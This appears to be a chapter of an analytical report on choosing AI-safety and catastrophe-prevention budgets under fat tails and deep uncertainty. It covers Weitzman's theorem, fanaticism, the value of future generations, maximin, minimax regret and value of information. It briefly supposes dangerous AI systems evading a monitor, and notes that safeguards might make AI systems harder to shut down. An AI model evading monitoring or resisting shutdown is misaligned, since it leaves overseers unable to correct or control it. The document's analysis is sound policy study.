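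Taken literally, the theorem means that society should give up almost all its income to reduce the danger. Weitzman didn't recommend this. He made the result finite by setting a floor on consumption, below which people die, and derived the floor from the value of a statistical life. If θ is 2 and a life is worth 100 years of consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If the survival of civilization is worth 1,000 years of consumption per person, the floor is about 0.1 percent. An extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times as much at the higher floor as it is today, and a million times as much at the lower one. Nobody knows which value of survival is right, and raising it tenfold makes the worst case count up to a hundred times as much.

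The theorem applies only where losses could reach nearly everything people have. Extinction through loss of control meets that condition, but most cybercrime doesn't, because it threatens only part of people's wealth.

### Limits on the loss

Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are narrow. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he showed that a fat tail alone doesn't make expected utility infinite. In his simplified version, the probability of very low consumption is proportional to C^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is infinite only if θ is at least k + 2. For example, it is finite when k is 1.5 and θ is 2.5, but infinite when k is 1 and θ is 3.5.

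Nordhaus also checked whether economic disasters have a tail that fat. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that output fell by more than half in about 1 percent of country-years, and he concluded that the tail was not fat enough to produce the theorem's result. However, a country whose economy collapses can still trade with others and receive aid, so these cases are weak evidence about a disaster that affects the whole world.

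Nordhaus's strongest objection concerns Weitzman's original utility function, which treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. Suppose an asteroid might destroy humanity, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under this function, society should pay even if the probability of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Hardly anyone would accept this, so Nordhaus suggests treating zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

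Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, examined the effect of such a limit. He compared two distributions of global warming that both give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 4.1 percent under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.7 percent under the thin-tailed one. In his model, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1 ÷ (1 + T) of its present level, and θ is 2. The table, calculated from his formulas, shows the expected value of an extra unit of consumption if that value stops rising at a given temperature.

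| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

With the limit at 6°C, the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one, because it puts more probability on moderately severe warming. Pindyck concludes that whether a tail is fat or thin doesn't by itself determine how much to spend. He also thinks that if a near-existential threat is reasonably likely and people can do something about it, they should act without waiting for economists to agree on a utility function.

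Other economists objected that the theorem concerns only the first small unit of consumption set aside for the future. That unit can have infinite value without justifying the sacrifice of everything, since later units are worth less. Millner accepts this in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) but points out that the objection assumes people can set aside a guaranteed amount. Real policies only change the odds of disaster, and the total loss can then be infinite too. Under one common set of climate assumptions, Millner finds that the total loss is finite only if θ is below 1.5, the value that Growiec and Prettner think realistic.

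Millner thinks that limiting utility removes the infinity. He tried a utility function that stays finite at zero consumption, with a parameter that sets how bad zero consumption is. Lowering the parameter from 1 to 0.001 made a sure unit of future consumption about 100 million times as valuable, while raising it above 1 made little difference. He also cites a proof that, when utility has a limit, sufficiently improbable events can't change which of two policies is better. How improbable they must be depends on the limit, and choosing the limit requires deciding how bad the end of humanity would be.

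The replies refute the literal claim that willingness to pay is unlimited, but they do much less to weaken Weitzman's warning that the answer depends heavily on a number nobody can measure. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular form he had given them.

### Ranking threats with infinite harm

If two threats have infinite expected harm, the cost-effectiveness ratio can't rank measures against them. Suppose one measure cuts the probability of an infinite loss by half and another cuts it by a millionth. Each averts infinite expected harm, so each has a ratio of zero, whether it costs $1 or $1 trillion. Any measure against such a threat would also rank above every measure against a threat with finite expected harm, so measures against everyday harm to users would get no funding.

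Willingness to pay doesn't solve the problem, because people can't value protection against each catastrophe separately, as Martin and Pindyck's examples showed. A funder therefore needs a finite value for survival, or a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. The value chosen matters less when comparing measures that all reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose two programmes cost $50 million each, and one lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million and the other by 2 in 100 million. The second costs half as much per life whether only the 8 billion people alive today count ($312,500 against $625,000) or a trillion future people count as well (about $2,500 against $5,000).

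The value placed on survival matters a great deal when comparing extinction programmes with measures against ordinary harm. A programme that saves lives at $250,000 each would be more cost-effective than both extinction programmes under the narrower count and far less cost-effective under the wider one. Funders who disagree about the value of survival could still agree on how to divide money between preventing extinction from an engineered pathogen and preventing it from loss of control, if they agreed on how much each programme lowers the probability, but they would disagree about how much to leave for protecting chatbot users.

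### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Even with finite values, prioritizing by expected harm can direct a whole budget towards very unlikely events. If a disaster would destroy 10^30 future lives, reducing its probability by 1 in 10^20 saves 10 billion lives in expectation, more than curing every disease would save among people alive today. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such trades fanaticism.

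The main defence of accepting a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives starts with smaller gambles. Most people would give up a certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a 99 percent chance of saving 10,000. They would probably also accept a further 1 percent cut in that chance, to 98.01 percent, to save 100,000. After 2,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about 2 in a billion. Someone who prefers the original certainty to the final gamble must either reject one of the trades along the way or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse. Rejecting a trade is also hard to defend, because it means refusing to save ten times as many lives to avoid a 1 percent fall in the probability.

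Critics reply that the conclusion is absurd enough to cast doubt on the reasoning. A person who accepts it could lose everything to a stranger who promises a large enough reward, since almost any promise has some chance of being true. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites Monton and Smith as opponents of fanaticism. One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off.

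Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off causes trouble when many small efforts add up. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, spending $400 billion lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 1 in 1,000. If every dollar contributes equally, a $1 million grant lowers it by 1 in 400 million and saves about 12 lives in expectation, at $80,000 per life. A donor who ignores probabilities below one in a million would refuse all 400,000 such grants, although together they pass a cost-benefit test.

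Putting a limit on the value of survival avoids this difficulty. At $10 million per life, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid is worthwhile only if the chance of impact is above about 1 in 8,000. But the limit is arbitrary, and anyone who values survival more highly will reject it.

The objection is weaker for AI risk than for Nordhaus's asteroid, because the estimated risk isn't tiny. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent. But arguments for action don't always use such estimates. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that governments have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It appeals to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious and irreversible harm is no reason to postpone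 preventing it. The paper notes that experts generally agree the risk is above zero, but that alone would be too weak a basis for a duty, since the same is true of almost any technology. The surveys of worried researchers it cites are a better basis, because they give some reason to think the probability is large enough to matter.

### The value of future generations

Counting future people can change a cost-effectiveness ratio by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad discusses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years. If each lives for 100 years, the future contains 10^16 lives. Bostrom concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

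The calculation assumes that humanity would otherwise survive for all that time. Thorstad points out that even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires an extinction risk of no more than about 2 in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. If the risk were 20 percent in every century, reducing only this century's risk by the same millionth of a percentage point would save about 50 lives in expectation instead of 100 million.

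Thorstad develops the argument in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

value of the future = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent. Halving the risk in this century, without changing it in later ones, is worth half a century whatever the initial risk. A higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Lowering this century's risk by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, is worth 0.01 × v ÷ r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. That is a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 percent and five centuries when it is 0.2 percent.

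The result surprises people because a greater danger usually makes protection more valuable. It also holds under several changes to the model. If each century is more valuable than the one before, the future is worth more, but high risk reduces the benefit of safety work even further. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every future century would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would be worth only five ninths of a century.

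The argument is much weaker if the danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, new technology makes the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will become very low if people learn to manage it. The table uses Thorstad's model with a risk that starts at 20 percent per century and later falls to 0.1 percent.

| How long the danger lasts | Value of lowering this century's risk by one percentage point |
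|---|---|
| Forever | 0.05 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 0.19 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 4.1 centuries |
| 1 century | 10 centuries |

Thorstad thinks the hypothesis that the danger is temporary is poorly supported. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that his argument requires near certainty that the hypothesis is false. That seems right as a point about expected value. If there is a 10 percent chance that the danger lasts one century and a 90 percent chance that it lasts forever, a one-point reduction in risk is worth about one century, 20 times as much as in the simple model. But nearly all of that value comes from the 10 percent case, so a funder who distrusts gambles on unlikely but enormous benefits has reason to give it less weight.

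The same argument applies to biosecurity. Thorstad reexamines Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of extinction from biological disasters by 1 percent. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and one of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year. With a 20 percent risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Governments often pay that much for a year of life, but the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The programme could therefore pass a government's cost-benefit test and still be a poor choice for a donor who can give anywhere.

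Whether the loss of future people is a harm at all remains an open question. Millner notes that adding people whose lives are worth living benefits a society judged by total welfare, but not one judged by average welfare. He prefers to count only the welfare of each life above a set level. If an average life contains 10 units of welfare and the level is 8, a future life counts for 2 units, a fifth of its weight under total welfare.

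### Threat C with a fat tail

Threat C had a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing exactly 100 million people, and its $50 million programme removed 1 percent of that risk, at $500,000 per life saved. A real disaster could kill many more people. Suppose instead that deaths follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 100 million, and that any disaster large enough to kill 8 billion people causes extinction. Extinction would also prevent a trillion births over the next 10,000 years, assuming 100 million births a year, somewhat fewer than now. The table gives the cost per life saved if the programme cuts the risk of disasters of every size by 1 percent and nothing else ends humanity.

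| Deaths in a disaster | Counting people alive today | Also counting the next 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| At least 100 million, tail exponent 1.5 | $180,000 | $30,000 |
| At least 100 million, tail exponent 1.05 | $101,000 | $4,700 |

Threat B's programme cost $250,000 per life, so either fat tail moves C ahead of B, even if we don't count future people. The choice of tail matters more over the longer period, because about 1 percent of disasters lead to extinction when the exponent is 1.05, but only 0.14 percent do when it is 1.5.

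A 20 percent risk of extinction per century from other causes would shrink the expected future from 100 centuries to four. The two figures in the last column would rise to about $150,000 and $56,000, much closer to the figures for people alive today.

The table also assumes that the programme works against the worst disasters, which may be the hardest to prevent. Nordhaus argues that if no policy can stop the largest asteroids, they shouldn't affect the choice of policy, however much harm they would do. If C's programme prevents only disasters that leave survivors, it costs about $188,000 per life with an exponent of 1.5 and $121,000 with 1.05, whether or not future people count. A funder can investigate whether the programme would prevent the worst disasters by studying how it works, but no one can investigate the value of the next 10,000 years that way.

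## Choosing when probabilities are unknown

Every estimate of the cost per life for threat C relied on a guessed probability. Decision theorists have developed methods for choosing between options without one. A funder can use these methods to find out which guesses affect a decision, but will still have to make some guesses.

### A wide estimate and no agreed model

An estimate can be very uncertain and still come from a model that most people accept. The ransomware estimates varied enormously, but few people would dispute which factors the model multiplied, and better data would narrow the range. But researchers disagree about how loss of control would happen as well as how likely it is, so they haven't agreed on what to measure.

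*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines deep uncertainty as a situation where the people making a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely future events are. This uncertainty is greater than in Weitzman's theorem, where people know the shape of a distribution but not its spread.

Many cases lie between known probabilities and complete ignorance. In *'We simply do not know'*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of a risk known only to be between 1 and 5 percent. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between known and unknown probabilities, arguing that people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors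 also act as if they had probabilities for cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean they face no real uncertainty. He accepts that regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the odds.

### What an average hides

Suppose half of a panel of experts puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.2 percent and the other half at 20 percent. The average is 10.1 percent, which nobody on the panel believes. A panel that unanimously said 10.1 percent would have the same average, so readers can't tell from the average whether the experts disagree.

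The average is most misleading when a measure's usefulness depends on who is right. Suppose the optimists put the risk at 0.2 percent and think monitoring would remove half of it, while the pessimists put the risk at 20 percent and think monitoring would remove none of it because dangerous AI systems would evade the monitor. Multiplying the average risk by the average effect gives 10.1 percent × 25 percent, or about 2.5 percentage points of risk removed. Calculating the reduction for each group first and then averaging gives 0.05 points, a fiftieth as much.

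In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticises climate scientists for combining dozens of models into a single projection. When tested against past data, the average prediction has often had a smaller error than the average error of the individual models, but this can follow from arithmetic alone. If two models predict 2 and 4 degrees of warming and the truth is 5, their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The average prediction, 3, has a squared error of 4, which is lower than 5 but still higher than the better model's error of 1.

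Manski prefers to keep ranges rather than average them. In one of his examples, data from three doctors put a survival rate at 40 to 70 percent, 20 to 60 percent and 50 to 100 percent. If the true rate is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must be between 50 and 60 percent. If the ranges had not overlapped, at least one assumption would have been wrong, and an average would not have shown this.

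### One budget, three answers

Suppose a funder has $100 million a year to divide between everyday harm to users and biological attack. Everyday harm kills 1,000 users a year. Spending the whole budget on it saves 600 lives, and spending half saves 400. Spending the whole budget on biological attack would cut expected deaths from it by 12 percent, and spending half would cut them by 6 percent. Nobody knows how many deaths to expect from biological attack, so the funder considers three states of the world, in which attackers kill an expected 0, 2,000 or 10,000 people a year if nothing is spent to stop them. The table gives total expected deaths a year from both threats.

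| Spending | No danger | Moderate danger | Severe danger | Largest regret | Average at 60%, 30% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on users | 400 | 2,400 | 10,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Even split | 600 | 2,480 | 10,000 | 200 | 2,104 |
| All on biological attack | 1,000 | 2,760 | 9,800 | 600 | 2,408 |

A funder willing to give the three states probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent can calculate expected deaths and should spend everything on users.

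Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case, without using probabilities. Every option does worst when the danger is severe. In that case, spending everything on measures against biological attack leaves 9,800 deaths, the fewest of the three options, so a funder who follows maximin chooses it.

Minimax regret compares each result with the best one available in the same state:

regret = deaths under the chosen option − deaths under the best option for that state

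If the funder spends everything on protecting users and the danger is severe, 10,400 people die instead of 9,800, a regret of 600. Spending everything on protection against biological attack has the same regret if there is no danger. The even split never leads to more than 200 avoidable deaths, so it has the smallest maximum regret. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret in 1951 because he found maximin too pessimistic, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) recounts.

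Both rules can change their answer for odd reasons. If the funder counts deaths averted instead of deaths that remain, the worst result from spending everything on users is 600 lives saved, which is better than the worst result from either alternative. Maximin then favours users, reversing its earlier answer. Regret is the same under either count, but the choice that minimises it can depend on options that nobody picks. Suppose a fourth programme would save 1,700 lives if the danger is severe and cause 50 deaths otherwise. The even split's largest regret would rise to 700, and spending everything on biological attack would become the best choice, with a largest regret of 600. The new programme would not be chosen, because its own largest regret is 650.

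Giving each state an equal chance doesn't solve the problem. In this example it favours the even split. But if the funder divides "no danger" into two states, one where nobody attempts an attack and one where every attempt fails, equal chances favour spending everything on users.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses minimax regret to choose a climate policy. It tests each policy under models other than the one the policy was designed for and picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Gan used the same rule to choose fixed shares of compute for AI safety.

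### When the worst case should decide

Sunstein (2020) thinks in *Maximin* that the maximin rule is generally a terrible idea for regulation but makes sense in four situations. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already support removing the worst case, because it is either reasonably likely or bad enough to outweigh its tiny probability. The other two are when risks have fat tails and when the odds are completely unknown.

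The argument for maximin under ignorance comes from the philosopher John Rawls. He thought the rule plausible when people can't assign probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle. He imagines a choice between an option that leads to either $100 or being shot and one that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner adds that the principle applies only when the threat is realistic.

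The funder's choice above fits these conditions badly. Compared with the even split, spending everything against biological attack improves the worst case by only 2 percent and leads to 400 more deaths if there is no danger. The argument would be much stronger if the programme could remove 90 percent of a severe danger, because the worst case would then be 2,000 deaths instead of more than 10,000.

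Maximin's condition about gains is hard to meet for AI development as a whole, because stopping AI would remove the worst case but also lose improvements in medicine and income that people care about a great deal, some of which would save lives. Precaution can also use up the money for everything else. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown odds and as many lesser dangers, some with a 90 percent chance of happening, all of them expensive to remove. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the dangers that are very likely. He also notes that earlier writers' examples of when maximin applies, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

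Still, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has unknown odds and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. This is a good argument for the cheaper AI safety measures, which sacrifice little, but a weaker one for a long halt to AI development, which could also cause very large losses.

### Precaution as a legal duty

The recent legal argument is about whether governments have a choice about taking precautions. Druzin and colleagues describe several readings of the precautionary principle in international law. The weakest only allows governments to restrict a technology before the science is settled, which helps them defend the restriction in a trade dispute. A stronger reading requires them to act on plausible signs of serious harm. The strongest puts the burden of proof on developers, who may not release a product until they have shown it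 is safe.

Druzin and colleagues think AI developers should carry the burden of proof because they are best placed to understand their own systems. They admit that this reading of precaution lacks enough international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to hold that precaution reverses the burden of proof. Current US practice is far from requiring this of developers. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, found that officials often presented AI as unavoidable, leaving only the question of how to manage its risks.

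McGinnis, one of the critics Druzin and colleagues cite, argues that regulation of AI's threat to human existence should wait until regulators know more, because the benefits of AI are certain and experts don't agree that the threat exists. Druzin and colleagues answer that the main treaties require precautions to be cost-effective but don't require them to pass a cost-benefit test. League tables would therefore still be useful under a legal duty of precaution. But such a duty doesn't limit total spending, and a government trying to prevent several catastrophes would soon need a limit.

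Precaution can also support conflicting measures. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) uses the principle to argue for legal safeguards around AI systems themselves, because nobody can rule out that they have interests that matter morally. If such safeguards made AI systems harder to shut down, they could increase the risk of loss of control. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises the more basic problem that a precautionary rule needs a threshold for how probable a harm must be before anyone acts, and under deep uncertainty people can't tell whether a harm meets it. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic has the same problem.

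### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, which Lempert and others developed at the research organisation RAND, starts from a plan and looks for the conditions that would make it fail. Lempert and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how a plan performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
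3. They search the results for the few conditions that separate success from failure.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, test it again, and compare what each version gains with what it costs.

A water agency in Southern California used the method on its 25-year plan. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 simulated futures, where failure meant a total cost at least 20 percent above the original estimate. Most failures occurred when rainfall dropped by at least a tenth, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. Checking supplies every five years and correcting any shortfall cut the failures to about 30. The agency also chose to recycle and store more water early on, which cut them further to 25.

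The number of failures depends on which futures the analysts included, so it doesn't mean the plan had a 60 percent chance of failing. The combination of three conditions is more useful because the agency could monitor all of them.

A second example shows how much one hidden assumption can matter. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. The RAND team varied that assumption and 16 others, and found that the guarantee saved money at almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed it. Lempert and colleagues are describing their own method's successes, but readers can judge for themselves whether Congress would have paid nothing.

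*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes testing AI policies against thousands of scenarios. The method requires a model that connects spending to harm, which AI safety lacks. Analysts could still run several rough models and look for budgets that do tolerably well in all of them.

Funders can more easily adopt the idea of changing course in response to a signal. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that governments be able to act early and adjust their rules as conditions change. A funder could decide now to move $50 million to biosecurity if a new laboratory trial finds that AI doubles novices' success. Deciding in advance also makes the budget less likely to change in response to a frightening headline.

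### Break-even analysis and dominance

Break-even analysis replaces the question of how likely a disaster is with how likely it would have to be for a measure to pay:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (harm if the disaster happens × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a $50 million programme removes 5 percent of the yearly risk of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people. At $14.2 million per life, the epidemic would do $1.42 trillion of harm, so the programme's expected benefits exceed its cost if the yearly probability is above 0.07 percent. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave 0.3 percent for a human-caused epidemic at least that large. Even if that estimate were four times too high, the programme would still be worth funding. If the programme removes only 1 percent of the risk, however, the break-even probability rises to 0.35 percent, and the expected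 benefits fall slightly short of the cost. The funder can therefore decide without knowing the exact probability, but still has to estimate how much of the risk the programme removes.

The same approach works for rankings. In the example with three states, suppose "no danger" stays twice as likely as "moderate danger". Spending everything on users is best if the chance of severe danger is below 29 percent, the even split is best from 29 to 64 percent, and spending everything on biological attack is best above 64 percent. So two advisers who put the chance of severe danger at 2 percent and 25 percent should both recommend spending everything on users.

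Some choices can be made without probabilities. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option. Policy advisers have a similar aim when they recommend "no-regrets" measures, as in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to favour measures that avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. But few measures that cost money are strictly free of regret, because if the threat turns out to be harmless, the money would have done more good elsewhere. The clearest no-regrets measures, such as replacing an old filter with one that is cheaper and harder to fool, both save money and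 improve safety.

### Splitting the budget

With known and constant returns, a funder should put everything into the better programme. Manski shows that minimax regret leads to a split when the returns are uncertain. If programme A's return lies between L_A and U_A, programme B's lies between L_B and U_B, and either could be the better one, then:

share for B = (U_B − L_A) ÷ [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

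Suppose user protection (A) saves between 4 and 8 lives per million dollars and pandemic prevention (B) saves between 1 and 21. The formula gives 17 ÷ (17 + 7), so 71 percent of the money goes to pandemic prevention. With $100 million, the largest possible regret is then about 500 lives, compared with 1,700 if everything went to user protection and 700 if everything went to pandemic prevention.

Other disagreements are about values, such as whether future people count. A funder can then give each view a share of the budget and spend that share as someone who held the view would. Coefficient Giving calls this worldview diversification. It keeps one view from determining the whole budget just because it involves much larger numbers. Suppose that on one view a dollar spent on preventing extinction does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on protecting users, and on another it does a fifth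 as much. The average is about 500, so a funder who averaged the two would spend everything on preventing extinction.

The shares are hard to justify, though, because they depend on how the funder counts views. Suppose there are two views, one of them concern about catastrophe, and each gets half the money. If the funder then splits concern about catastrophe into one view about extinction and another about permanent dictatorship, equal shares would give catastrophe two thirds of the money, even though nothing about the world had changed.

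### Paying to find out

A funder can also spend money on learning which state of the world is real. The value of information is how much the expected result improves when the funder can choose after seeing the evidence. In the example with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the funder spends everything on users and expects 2,000 deaths. If a perfect study revealed the true state first, the funder would switch to measures against biological attack whenever the danger was severe, and expected deaths would fall to 1,940. The last $50 million spent on users saves 200 lives, or one per $250,000, so the funder should pay at most about $15 million for a study that saves 60.

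Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study detects a severe danger 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time. After an alarm, the chance of severe danger is 47 percent, and the funder should switch to the even split. This saves about 18 lives in expectation, worth about $4.4 million. If the study gave false alarms 30 percent of the time, the chance after an alarm would be 23 percent, which is below the 29 percent at which the funder should change the budget. The study would then be worth nothing because its result would not change the funder's decision.

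By this standard, another survey about the chance of extinction looks like a poor use of money, because months of discussion hardly changed the views of AI experts or superforecasters. Comparing the later research of people who did and didn't attend a safety workshop looks better, because it would be cheap and could change the workshop's place in the ranking. Timing matters too, since a study of AI models can be out of date by the time it is published.

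### Who writes the list

Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, but someone has to list the possible states, and the choice of states can change the answer. In the budget example, if the list leaves out severe danger, spending everything on users dominates the other two options. If the funder adds a fourth state, in which biological attacks kill 100,000 people a year and no spending can prevent them, maximin also favours spending everything on users, because only protecting users improves the new worst case. If spending can instead still reduce that larger danger by 12 percent, minimax regret favours spending everything on preventing biological attacks.

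Dominitz and Manski warn that a list that is too short makes good options look dominated, while one that is too long fails to rule out bad options. They think the list should be realistic, but admit that it is still difficult to decide what counts as realistic. They also say that no rule for choosing among the remaining options is best in general. Robust decision making also has the weakness of relying on judgments about what to include, because the analysts choose the ranges. But they can at least publish the ranges, so that a critic can extend one and run the model again.

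One advantage of using probabilities is that a funder can include a far-fetched scenario and give it a small weight. Under maximin or minimax regret, the funder must either leave the scenario out or give it as much influence as any other. In the version where spending still removes 12 percent of the larger danger, the fourth state changes the best budget only if its probability is above about 1.8 percent. A funder who is confident that the probability is well below that has a better reason to ignore the scenario than one who just left it out.
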